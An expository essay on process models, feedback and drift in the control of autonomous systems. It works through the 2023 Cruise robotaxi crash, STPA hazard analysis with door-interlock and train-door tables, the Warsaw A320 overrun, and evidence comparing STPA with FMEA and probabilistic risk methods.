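# Process models, feedback and drift in the control of autonomous systems

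## The control loop and the controller's picture of the process

A controller chooses and issues commands to keep a system within limits. It may be a program, a person, a company or a regulator. It acts on a process model, which represents the system's current state, how the system responds to commands and how it can change. When the model is wrong, a command that looks reasonable can do harm. This problem is as old as automatic control, and it gets harder when a system acts faster than anyone can check on it or changes after its release.

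In a collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a vehicle and the organisations around it each had a wrong process model. The vehicle was a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the reports into a single timeline and drew the safety lessons that neither firm had been asked to draw.

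### What the vehicle registered and what it did

At about 9:29 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at 21.7 mph without braking. The impact threw her into the lane of the Cruise car alongside. The Cruise car sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph.

After any collision, Cruise's software used its tracks of nearby objects to work out which side of the car had been hit. The woman was so close to the front bumper that the laser sensors picked up only her raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The design called for an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but for pulling over to the outermost lane after a side impact, which the design treated as milder. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software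 did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again to pull over, with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because her body resisted its motion and a front wheel spun. The mismatch in rotation between the wheels put the car into a degraded mode that brought it to a halt. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no failed sensor, actuator or computer, and no software fault.

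Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman uses figures from the same report to argue that braking when she entered the lane, 21.5 feet ahead, would have prevented any contact. They do not disagree about the car's second movement. Exponent itself wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

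### What the company and its regulators knew

Contractors at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car's video and audio within about five seconds, when it was already pulling over. Koopman infers that they knew of the dragging almost at once, while Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of it that night. These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the remote staff were not employees and the two operators whose recollections matter most never gave Quinn Emanuel an interview.

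Cruise's incident team had a 14-second clip that ended before the car moved again. At 12:16 a.m. the communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. They did not know this was false. The full video became available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified nobody until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity deduced from remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and he posted this to the team. More than 100 employees knew by the morning's meetings with officials, so ignorance does not explain why staff were still giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon.

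Cruise planned to play the full video in those meetings and wait for questions. Nobody described the dragging aloud to the state or federal vehicle regulators. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage officials saw ended at the first stop and that they learned of the later movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel judged that Cruise had played the full version or tried to, but a forensic review could not establish which video the department saw. The department received the missing footage on October 13 and suspended Cruise's permit on October 24.

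The September 2024 *Consent Order* from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records that Cruise sent the agency the full video on October 3, then filed one-day and ten-day reports whose written accounts left out everything after the first stop. The first report to describe the dragging came on November 3. Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million penalty. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, later announced a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under the agreement, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's earlier finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

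### The parts of a control loop

A home heating system is a simpler loop with the same parts. The thermostat is the controller. The room and its heater are the controlled process, the system that the commands are supposed to influence. Switching the heater on or off is a control action, or command. The thermometer supplies feedback, which is information about the state of the process that reaches the controller.

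Suppose the owner worries about frozen pipes. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold to prevent harm to people, such as keeping the room above 5 °C. A hazard is a system state that leads to harm under some worst-case conditions. A room at 1 °C is a hazard because the pipes could freeze if the night gets colder. If the owner removes the thermometer and runs the heater from a clock, control becomes open loop, meaning that commands go out with no feedback on their effect. This may work all winter, but if someone leaves a window open, the heater will not run longer to make up for the lost heat.

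Information counts as feedback only if it reaches the controller. The cameras captured the woman's legs, but those images never corrected her position in the collision software. For four hours, the full video was on Cruise's servers while people in a virtual war room argued about headlines.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), the standard text of this school of safety engineering, lists four conditions for control. The controller must have a goal, such as the set temperature, and a model of the process, and it must be able to observe the state of the process and act on it. The robotaxi had a goal (get out of traffic) and could act on it very well. This ability was partly why its wrong model was so dangerous, since a car with a dead motor would have stayed where it was.

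The model holds three sorts of information: the present state, the control laws (the relationships among the variables that the controller is supposed to maintain) and the ways in which the process can change from one state to another. A thermostat's model needs only one or two variables, while a model for controlling air traffic needs a great many. The Cruise car's model had the present state wrong, since it put the woman at the car's side. The rule linking a side impact to a pullover worked as its designers had specified. The model also left out a possible change of state. Nearly five seconds before the car hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between the two, but the planning software compared each path only with the car's own route and did not check whether they might hit each other.

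### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older safety techniques such as fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through combinations of failures, mostly assume that harm starts when a component fails, so the remedy is more reliable components or backups. Leveson accepts this for the relatively simple electromechanical systems of the past but argues that it no longer holds for systems full of software, people and organisations. Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as the result of inadequate control, in which nothing in the system enforced the safety constraint. Often every part meets its specification, and the accident happens because the controller's model doesn't match the process. The controller then issues a dangerous command, fails to issue a necessary one, issues a good one too early or too late, or applies it for too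 long or too short a time.

Such a command is an unsafe control action when it leads to a hazard in its particular context. For example, pulling over after a scrape along the door clears the road for other traffic, but the same command is catastrophic when a person is under the car. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the procedure for finding these combinations of command and context before they occur.

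The Cruise collision fits STAMP well, with some reservations. Exponent did not have time to evaluate all of the software's design, so its failure to find a fault is weaker evidence than a finding that there was none. The mislabelled lane edge also looks very much like a defective part, if map data counts as a part. But that diagnosis would have led Cruise to correct the map, which might have kept this car still on this street while leaving the rest of the fleet liable to misjudge a collision somewhere else. The recall notice from NHTSA (2023) covered 950 units and named the collision detection subsystem, which could wrongly make a car pull over after a crash.

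A sceptic can also object that almost any accident can be described in hindsight as a mismatch between model and process, so the label explains little. This objection is partly right. Leveson reports that her approach has proved more effective and cheaper than the older techniques, but she invented it and is describing her own group's experience. The label becomes useful when an analyst can say beforehand which commands would be dangerous if a particular assumption were false.

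### How a model comes to be wrong

Designers can build a model that is wrong from the start. Cruise's planning software had no way to represent a crash between two neighbouring road users, and even good sensor data during the drive would not have corrected this.

A model can also start out accurate and become inaccurate. The car had detected and tracked the woman accurately for about 35 seconds, until the Nissan struck her. Within a second of the impact, tracking became intermittent.

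The model can also be wrong only temporarily, until feedback arrives, as Cruise's incident team's was between 9:29 p.m. and 3:45 a.m. A thermostat with its thermometer inside a thick casing has a minor version of the same problem. Its reading is some minutes out of date, so the heater keeps running after the room is warm enough. The harm from a delay depends on which commands the controller issues before the feedback arrives. The robotaxi set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, far too soon for the remote staff to object. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. Waiting would block a lane, and Cruise had already drawn a lot of public criticism for blocked lanes.

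People who work on these systems tend to use "drift" for several different problems, which need different remedies.

Drift of the estimate is a growing error in the controller's picture of the present state, caused by missing or late feedback. The process itself behaves as before. If the thermometer sticks at 19 °C, the thermostat does nothing while the room keeps cooling. The error's size depends on how long the gap in feedback lasts and how quickly the process changes, and this relationship can be described mathematically.

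A change in the process means that the controlled process behaves differently, so a model that was correct becomes wrong even if every sensor is accurate. If someone replaces a heater with one twice as powerful, the thermostat overshoots despite accurate readings. New measurements alone do not fix this, and the controller has to compare the response it expected with the response it got. Something like this comparison stopped the robotaxi. The woman's body had changed how the car responded to its motor, and the wheel-speed mismatch triggered the halt, although the software never corrected its estimate of where she was.

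Erosion of safeguards is the gradual weakening of checks through ordinary adjustments that are each reasonable on their own. Koopman conjectures that the pullover may have come about this way. Critics had attacked robotaxis for stopping and obstructing traffic, and a series of design decisions made in response could have produced a car that moves off after a collision without human approval. Nobody has established that this happened. There is somewhat stronger evidence about Cruise's incident playbook, which one interviewee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned that night because it was "too manually intensive". A single night does not show a trend, but this is the usual kind of reason for dropping a safeguard. Better sensors do not prevent such erosion, because the people who should act on the readings have dropped the step in which they would do so.

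### Loops inside loops

The robotaxi's software controlled its motor and brakes, and was itself part of the process that others controlled. Remote operators could intervene in a single car. Cruise controlled the fleet through software releases and decisions about where and when to run it. Regulators controlled Cruise through permits, recalls and reporting rules. Each level sends commands to the level below, receives feedback from it, and needs its own model of it.

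These models differ in content: the car's software needed to locate one woman to within a few feet, while Cruise's executives needed to know what the fleet would do in the next collision of this kind. On the afternoon of October 3, engineers asked whether to ground the cars until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding them, given the fleet's overall record. The chief executive reportedly called the accident an "edge case", which was a claim about the controlled process. Cruise recalled the software five weeks later.

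The higher levels seldom observe the street, so they depend on reports from the level below, which can arrive on schedule and still give a false picture. NHTSA already required a report within one day of a crash and an update on the tenth day, with a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise filed both on time but left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Under the settlement, the agency added reports every 90 days, including one on each material software update, because such an update changes the process the regulator oversees. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise because it judged the cars unsafe and found that the company had misrepresented safety information, which hindered the department in evaluating them.

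Cruise also received bad information. The fire department's first public statement did not mention the Nissan, and early press reports blamed the robotaxi alone. Cruise's leaders spent the night correcting this one real error, which took attention they might have given to finding out what their car had done.

### Does every controller need a model?

Leveson's requirement that a controller have a model is related to a well-known mathematical result. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that gives a response $r$ to each state $s$ of a system. The state and the response together determine an outcome $z$. Good regulation means keeping the outcomes as predictable as possible, that is, minimising their entropy $H(Z)$. If a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state, and those responses lead to different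 outcomes, it is not optimal, because always choosing a suitable one of them would lower the entropy. If the responses lead to the same outcome, the variation is unnecessary. The simplest optimal regulator therefore follows a fixed rule, $r = h(s)$.

Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system, but it can be much simpler than the slogan suggests. A table that matches states to responses would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything, and so would a constant if one response suits every state. The theorem also covers only the best and simplest regulators, which leaves out most working controllers. Its mathematics allows the response to depend on the true state, so it doesn't help a regulator that has lost track of that state, as the robotaxi had.

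Recent work comes closer to proving the slogan, but under stronger assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, Abel, Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode a predictive model of its environment in its behaviour. Their proof recovers the model by having the agent choose between goals and inferring probabilities from its choices. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more competent and the goals become longer. An agent that looks only one step ahead needs no such model. The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes its environment and that the environment's rules stay fixed, so it does not cover cases where feedback is missing or the process changes.

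Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and colleagues (2025) showed in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can always interpret a system that regulates successfully as holding beliefs about its surroundings and updating them from its senses. The beliefs may be trivial, and it is the observer who attributes them to the system. On this view, a controller may work well without having any component that is its process model. An engineer can still ask what would have to be true of the process for the controller's commands to be safe.

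## Listing what the controller must know

In STPA, the analyst asks what must be true for each command to be safe. The analyst starts from the harm to avoid, works out which commands could cause it and under what conditions, and then lists the facts that the controller must have right. That list specifies the process model, and each fact on it needs a source of feedback. In their handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) work through the whole procedure using the example of the unit that automatically applies an airliner's wheel brakes after landing.

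### From losses to dangerous commands

The analysis begins with losses, which are what the system's stakeholders refuse to lose, such as lives, the aircraft, a mission or sometimes a reputation. The analyst then derives hazards from the losses, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. A hazard must describe a state of the whole system. "Brake failure" does not qualify because it is only one possible cause, and listing it would limit the search to broken brakes. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, which the analyst can later split into narrower ones. For the airliner, the narrower hazards include too little deceleration after landing, and braking during takeoff after V1, the speed beyond which the pilots can no longer safely stop on the runway. The analyst can restate a hazard as a safety constraint, for example that the aircraft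 must slow down at a certain rate within a certain time of landing.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of what controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. The flight crew sits above the brake control unit, which sits above the hydraulic brakes. The analyst assigns each controller responsibilities, and each responsibility implies something the controller must know. To brake automatically on landing, the unit must know that the aircraft has landed, which it can learn from a switch that detects weight on the wheels. To release the brakes in a skid, it must know that the wheels are skidding, which it can work out from their speed. The crew must switch the unit off if it malfunctions, so they need an indication of the malfunction. Sometimes the diagram alone shows that a controller lacks feedback it needs to carry out a responsibility.

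Next, for each command, the analyst looks for contexts in which withholding it, giving it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong duration would lead to a hazard. Mistiming includes giving commands in the wrong order. A command of the wrong strength or in the wrong direction, such as braking harder on one side, counts as giving a hazardous command. Leveson and Thomas state that these four categories are provably complete. This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can only be wrong in its content, timing or duration. The categories may cover every kind of error, but the analyst can still miss a context in which an error would be hazardous.

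In one entry for the airliner, the automatic brake provides the brake command during a normal takeoff. The context, "during a normal takeoff", describes the aircraft's actual state. Beginners often write instead that the unit brakes "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", which Leveson and Thomas mark as a mistake. The danger comes from the actual state, and a false belief is only one possible reason for the command. A programming error could apply the brakes on takeoff even if the process model was accurate, and an analyst who had written the false belief into the entry would not look for that error. Engineers can also convert the correct entry directly into a rule they can test: the unit must not command braking during a normal takeoff. The unit could not follow a rule against braking on a false belief, because it cannot tell which of its beliefs are false.

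The analyst considers the controller's beliefs only at the last step, when working backwards from each entry to explain how it could happen. The explanation may be a failed computer, a bad decision rule, a command from another controller or a wrong process model. This step also covers correct commands that never take effect, which need their own feedback.

### The interlock, worked through

Leveson gives a smaller example in which every case can be written out. A high-energy power source sits behind a door that a person opens and closes by hand. An automatic controller must switch the power off when the door opens and back on when it closes. The hazard is a person's exposure to the energy source, and the safety constraint is that the power must be off whenever the door is not fully closed.

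The controller's process model has two variables, door position and power. Door position can be fully closed, at least partly open, or unknown. Power can be on, off, or unknown. Since each variable has three values, there are nine contexts for each command.

These contexts describe what the controller knows, since a real door is never in an "unknown" position, while the entries in the previous example described the true state. Let $K$ be the set of true states consistent with what the controller knows. A choice is safe in that context only if it would be safe in every state in $K$. If the door position is unknown, the door may be open, so any choice the controller makes must be safe with the door open.

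Giving the "power off" command never creates this hazard, and neither does withholding "power on", although either may leave people without power they need. The other two choices, giving "power on" and withholding "power off", have the following effects.

| Door position | Power | Withholding "power off" | Giving "power on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | On | Safe | Safe |
| Fully closed | Off | Safe | Safe |
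| Fully closed | Unknown | Safe | Safe |
| Open or partly open | On | **Unsafe** | **Unsafe** |
| Open or partly open | Off | Safe | **Unsafe** |
| Open or partly open | Unknown | **Unsafe** | **Unsafe** |
| Unknown | On | **Unsafe** | **Unsafe** |
| Unknown | Off | Safe | **Unsafe** |
| Unknown | Unknown | **Unsafe** | **Unsafe** |

A "power on" command is dangerous when the door is open, even if the power is already on, because it could cancel a "power off" command that is still on its way. It is also dangerous for the controller to wait too long to cut the power after the door opens, or to restore it while the door is still closing. The commands are momentary, so the category for stopping too soon or lasting too long does not apply.

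The table has ten unsafe entries. If the designer leaves out "unknown", only four rows remain, with three unsafe entries. The other seven are missing from the analysis, though they can still occur in the machine.

Suppose a technician shuts down the controller while the door is closed and the power is off, then opens the door to work inside. A colleague restarts the controller. The door variable can only be "open" or "closed", so the software restores the last value it stored, "closed". It then turns on the power, as it is instructed to do when the door is closed, and the technician is exposed. The door sensor works, but it reports only changes, and the door was opened while the controller was off. If the variable could also be "unknown", the software would start with that value and keep the power off until it received a new reading.

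Leveson recommends treating every variable that describes the controlled process as unknown at startup and after a temporary shutdown, until the controller receives a new reading. She also recommends a time limit on the wait, since a computer will otherwise wait forever if no reading arrives. She words the door constraint as "when the door is not closed" so that it also covers a door whose position is unknown. A programmer could satisfy the wording "when the door is open" without handling that case.

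When the interlock software has no reading, it could simply assume the worst, that the door is open and the power is on. Every row containing an "unknown" gives the same answers as the corresponding row with the worst value filled in. This works because the same assumption is the cautious one for both commands. In many systems, no single assumption is cautious for every command. Even in the interlock, if the software records "open" when it has no reading, a technician cannot tell from the record that a sensor has stopped reporting.

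The controller's model can still be wrong after the table is filled in. If the sensor reports a closed door while the door is open, the model matches one of the "safe" rows while the technician is in danger. Leveson prefers to run the power circuit through the door, so that opening the door breaks the circuit and no controller needs to know whether the door is open. If this is impractical, a light can show people whether the power is on, but bulbs burn out, so she suggests that a lit lamp should indicate the safe state.

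### Context tables for larger systems

The nine-row table is a small context table. Thomas (2012) developed this tool in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* because analysts had been applying STPA without a rigorous procedure. He writes a hazardous control action as four items, $(S, T, CA, C)$: the controller, whether it provides the command, the command itself, and the context. A context combines conditions, each of which gives one variable a value. The variables come from the wording of the hazards. If a hazard mentions a person in the doorway, the controller needs a variable for the doorway, because otherwise nobody could design it to command the doors safely.

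If the variables can take $k_1, k_2, \dots, k_n$ values, there are $k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_n$ contexts. This number grows quickly, so Thomas merges rows in which a variable makes no difference. His example is an automatic door controller on a train, with three hazards: doors closing on a person, doors opening when the train is moving or not aligned with a platform, and people being unable to get out in an emergency. For the command to open the doors, he considers whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is aligned with a platform. The eight combinations reduce to five rows. Opening is hazardous whenever the train is moving, and also when it has stopped away from a platform with no emergency. In an emergency on a stopped train, opening is safe unless it happens too late. He covers withholding the command in a separate table.

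The tables can reveal conflicts within a design. If there is a fire while the train is moving, passengers could fall out if the doors open, but they are trapped with the fire if the doors stay shut. Thomas marks opening the doors as hazardous in this case and notes that this assumes passengers can escape into the next car. Someone needs to check that assumption on the actual train, and that person may not work on the door controller.

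Thomas's tables give each variable two values. Adding a third, "unknown", reveals cases where the controller has no safe default. Suppose the train has stopped away from a platform and the controller cannot detect whether there is an emergency. Opening the doors is hazardous unless there is an emergency, in which case keeping them closed is hazardous. The designers must therefore provide either reliable information about emergencies or a way out that does not depend on the door controller, such as a manual release.

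Merging rows can also hide cases. In the table for withholding the open command, one row covers a stopped train that is not aligned with a platform and has no emergency. Thomas enters "doesn't matter" for whether someone is in the doorway and marks withholding as not hazardous. This is hard to reconcile with his hazard of doors closing on a person, because leaving the doors shut on someone is dangerous wherever the train has stopped. Expanding the merged row reveals this second conflict between hazards.

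Even a fully expanded table covers only the variables in it. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars with an anti-theft device that disabled the car if it moved with the engine off. On ferries in Washington state, the cars moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and they blocked the ferries at the dock until tow trucks arrived. A table of engine states and vehicle motion would have included this combination and marked it as theft. The designers needed a variable for whether something else was carrying the car.

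### How the brake controller's model goes wrong

After identifying a dangerous command, the analyst looks for the controller's beliefs that would make it seem reasonable. Suppose the automatic brake does nothing while the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing. The brake controller's process model might wrongly show that the aircraft has already stopped or is still in the air. Leveson and Thomas trace such errors to four flaws in the feedback.

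The feedback may be wrong. A failed wheel-speed sensor can report that the wheels are not turning, and a failed air/ground switch can report that they carry no weight. An attacker who sends false readings produces the same error in the process model. A second sensor or a plausibility check may catch the false reading.

A controller can misread or ignore correct feedback. During anti-skid braking, a wheel's speed can drop to zero for a moment while the aircraft is still moving fast. The sensor correctly reports zero, but the software treats the aircraft as stopped. Adding more wheel-speed sensors would reinforce the error. The remedy is to change how the software interprets the reading, for example by requiring the speed to stay low for some time or by comparing it with another measurement of the aircraft's motion.

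The feedback may also arrive late or never. Engineers filter sensor signals to remove noise, but filtering may delay the wheel-speed reading, so the unit detects the touchdown too late. A lost connection has a similar effect, especially if the software substitutes a default value for the missing reading.

Finally, the necessary feedback may not exist. If the designers provide no fault indication for the brake unit, a crew responsible for switching off a faulty unit cannot know when to do so. Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz contributed another example to the handbook, from a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops. The simulator's software did not reproduce the dip, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and longer than they needed to. Programming the missing movement was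 a better solution than stronger pedals or more training, which would have treated the symptom.

The analyst has to continue until the explanation reaches something an engineer can change. Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave one scenario unfinished at the point where the unit "does not receive" a touchdown signal, then complete it with possible reasons: a wet runway that keeps the wheels from spinning up, a filter delay, a crosswind landing in which the two sides of the aircraft touch down at different times, or broken sensors. Neither the wet runway nor the crosswind landing requires a faulty part.

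### Warsaw and the danger of a proxy

A Lufthansa Airbus A320 encountered those two conditions when it landed at Warsaw in September 1993. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forward to slow an aircraft on the runway, and they are dangerous in flight. The A320's software therefore prevented the pilots from deploying them until it determined that the aircraft was on the ground.

No sensor measures "on the ground" directly. The software tested for a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more, according to Thomas's teaching slides, *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (2018). These proxies usually work, because in a normal landing the aircraft's weight settles on both struts and the runway spins the wheels. At Warsaw, the aircraft landed one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on a film of water.

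Thomas gives a delay of 4 seconds for the wheel brakes and 9 seconds for the reversers. By the time the reversers deployed, the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. It overran the end and caught fire. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Thomas focuses on the software and does not settle how much of the overrun was due to the delay and how much to the approach and the weather. His account does show why ordinary checks missed the problem. The aircraft had redundant weight sensors, wheel-speed sensors and computers. Engineers tested it by simulating single failures and by confirming that the reversers stayed shut until several sensors agreed. Duplicate sensors guard against one of them breaking, but they all measure the same proxy, which was misleading in a crosswind on a wet runway even though every sensor was accurate.

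After the accident, Airbus lowered the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2. The software now recognises an uneven landing sooner, but a smaller load also counts as a landing, which reduces the margin against deploying reversers in the air. Because the software used weight as a proxy for landing, one threshold governed both hazards, and the designers had to trade one against the other.

In other accidents, sensors have misrepresented the aircraft's state for different reasons. In 2008, the tyres of a Learjet 60 disintegrated during takeoff in South Carolina, and the pilots tried to stop. Debris had damaged the landing-gear sensors, so the computer treated the aircraft as airborne, blocked the reversers and increased thrust. Four people died. At Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the weight switches did not activate, so the software treated it as still airborne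 and did not deploy the reversers. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forward into an embankment.

For each item of feedback, the analyst should ask under what conditions the reading would differ from the fact it represents. Crosswinds and wet runways are ordinary conditions for an airliner, so an analyst who asked this about the weight switches before the first flight could have listed both.

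### How well STPA performs

In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) compared an STPA of TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, with a high-quality fault tree that the research organisation MITRE had built for the US aviation regulator. She judged the STPA more comprehensive, though she had the fault tree's results available to her. Leveson and Thomas later went further, writing that in many comparisons STPA found every causal scenario the older techniques found and many more, at much lower cost.

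Work on a real weapon system provides better evidence of practical value. Pereira, Lee and Howard applied STPA to the US missile defence system before its first deployment, looking for ways it could launch an interceptor by accident. Leveson reports that they found several that nobody had known about. A fictionalised example in her book shows the kind of problem. The system enables firing when operators enter a "weapons free" command and it has at least one active track, a radar record of a possible incoming missile. Three criteria can retire an old track, and operators may switch off any of them. If they switch off all three, tracks never expire, and a mistaken "weapons free" entry can enable firing when no missile is coming. No part has failed, so a method that begins with failures has no obvious way to find this scenario.

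Independent comparisons are less one-sided. They usually compare STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list how each part could fail and trace the consequences upward. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They compared the outcome with an earlier STPA of the same system and concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

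Two features of the study limit what this shows. Sulaman had also led the earlier STPA, so knowledge from one analysis could have carried over to the other. The FMEA was also much broader than the technique Leveson criticises, covering software defects, interface errors, timing constraints and attackers impersonating a measuring device. An FMEA that includes wrong behaviour by working software already shares part of STPA's approach. The finding counts against the claim that only STPA can find such scenarios, but it is weaker evidence about FMEA as a hardware engineer might practise it.

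*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports on 21 students at the University of Stuttgart who were trained in fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA, then used them to identify safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective and fault tree analysis the least, but STPA also took the most time. The other two took about equally long. At least for beginners, this contradicts the claim by STPA's developers that it costs less. The comparison might turn out differently on a large industrial system, where a fault tree can grow enormous, and the experimenters wanted to repeat the work with professionals.

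In radiotherapy, *A system safety approach for tomographic* (2019) found that STPA identified more causal scenarios than FMEA for a cancer treatment system. Several studies agree that STPA tends to produce longer lists. A longer list may include more real dangers, or it may divide the same danger into more entries. Length also doesn't establish reliability, meaning that two trained teams working separately on the same system would produce much the same list. A test would give both teams the same material, measure how much their lists overlap, and compare each list with a reference prepared beforehand to count missed dangers and false alarms. Results from twenty-one students and a handful of case studies cannot settle how well professionals using STPA would do on such a test. A company that commissions a single STPA should treat its output as one team's findings.

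### The dispute over probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, in which the analyst lists a dangerous command even if safeguards exist and even if an accident would require unlucky circumstances. In probabilistic risk assessment, by contrast, analysts break an accident into events, estimate the probability of each and combine these estimates into a figure for the whole system.

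Thomas's account of fault trees includes an example from the original work at Bell Laboratories, a hot water tank that bursts if the relief valve sticks and the temperature control also fails. Suppose the temperature control fails once in a hundred years and the valve sticks on one occasion in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, the tank will burst at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

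per year. A figure like this is useful to anyone with a limited budget. It shows that the relief valve matters in every route to a burst tank, and it allows an engineer to compare the benefit of a second valve with that of a better thermostat. It also gives a regulator a basis for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. STPA can rank its findings by the severity of the loss they lead to, but an analyst who hands over two hundred scenarios, all potentially fatal, has given the engineers little help in choosing where to start.

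Leveson replies that the arithmetic covers only what someone can assign a failure rate to, and that most of the dangerous flaws in modern systems fall outside it. She cites an explosion in a US Air Force system that had two relief valves. An extensive quantitative analysis had found that both were unlikely to fail together. The primary valve stuck, but faulty indicator wiring showed it as open, so the operator never opened the secondary valve. The analysis had treated the valves as separate safeguards, but both were disabled by a design error to which nobody had assigned a probability. In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas add the Boeing 787's battery problems in 2013. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

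Thomas goes further and argues that estimating the probability of a flawed requirement makes no sense. A requirement is either flawed or safe, so any figure between 0 and 100 per cent only shows that the engineers have not finished their work. He applies similar reasoning to people. Before the explosion at the Texas City refinery in 2005, operators bypassed the standard venting procedure. Supervisors had encouraged this because it shortened the startup and had worked many times before. Anyone who knew that could have predicted the bypass, which a risk model might have treated as a random lapse.

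The argument about requirements goes too far. A probability can describe incomplete knowledge, and engineers have incomplete knowledge when they decide how much more to test. An engineer who thinks a requirement has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed has a reason to examine it before one with a 1 per cent chance. Thomas is right, though, that the figure does not help anyone find the flaw, and that people can easily mistake a guess for a measurement once it is in the calculation. FMEA has this weakness too. Sulaman and colleagues multiply scores from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detectability to get a priority number. On their scale, a cause that existing checks almost always catch scores 5 for detectability, which raises its priority.

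The more basic problem is that a risk calculation sums over scenarios that somebody has listed. If the scenarios do not overlap,

$$P_{\text{accident}} = P_{\text{listed}} + P_{\text{unlisted}},$$

and the calculation supplies only the first term. Even with perfect estimates, the result is a lower bound. For a tank with two well-understood valves, the second term may be negligible. For software that acts on a model of its surroundings, it may be most of the total. This favours using STPA first, to find the scenarios, and then estimating probabilities for the parts that have a record of failures, such as valves and sensors. Where no such record exists, an estimate should stay out of the product and appear separately as an opinion.

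### Signs that an analysis is incomplete

No procedure can prove that an analysis is complete, but some signs that it is incomplete are visible in its documents. If a dangerous command matches none of the listed hazards, the list is missing a hazard. If a variable in the process model has no feedback behind it, the design relies on a guess about its value. Variables without an "unknown" value, cells marked "not applicable" without a reason, and scenarios that stop at "operator error" or "signal not received" also indicate unfinished work.

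A second team can reveal omissions that the documents do not. Biologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping by looking at how many animals turn up in both, and the same logic applies to lists of dangerous commands. If one team finds $n_A$ and another finds $n_B$, with $m$ in common, a rough estimate of the total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m}.$$

If one team lists 40 dangers and another lists 30, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about 10 are probably still missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every danger is equally easy to find. Teams with the same training tend to find and miss the same things, so the true number missing is likely to be higher.

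The clearest sign that the analysis must be reopened is an incident or near miss in operation that matches none of the listed scenarios, or matches one that the design was supposed to prevent. During the design phase, Space Shuttle engineers had identified the hazard of foam damaging the thermal protection. Leveson recounts that in the years before foam destroyed *Columbia*, the programme had dropped its process for updating hazard analyses after in-flight anomalies. The governing standard required a review only when the design was new or had changed, so a foam strike in flight did not oblige anyone to revisit the analysis.

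## How error grows when commands are not followed by feedback

An STPA can show that a controller lacks feedback about a fact it depends on, but not how long the controller can safely operate without that feedback. That time depends on how reliably commands take effect and on whether an uncorrected error shrinks, stays the same or grows. For simple processes, an engineer can calculate it.

### Commands that either work or fail

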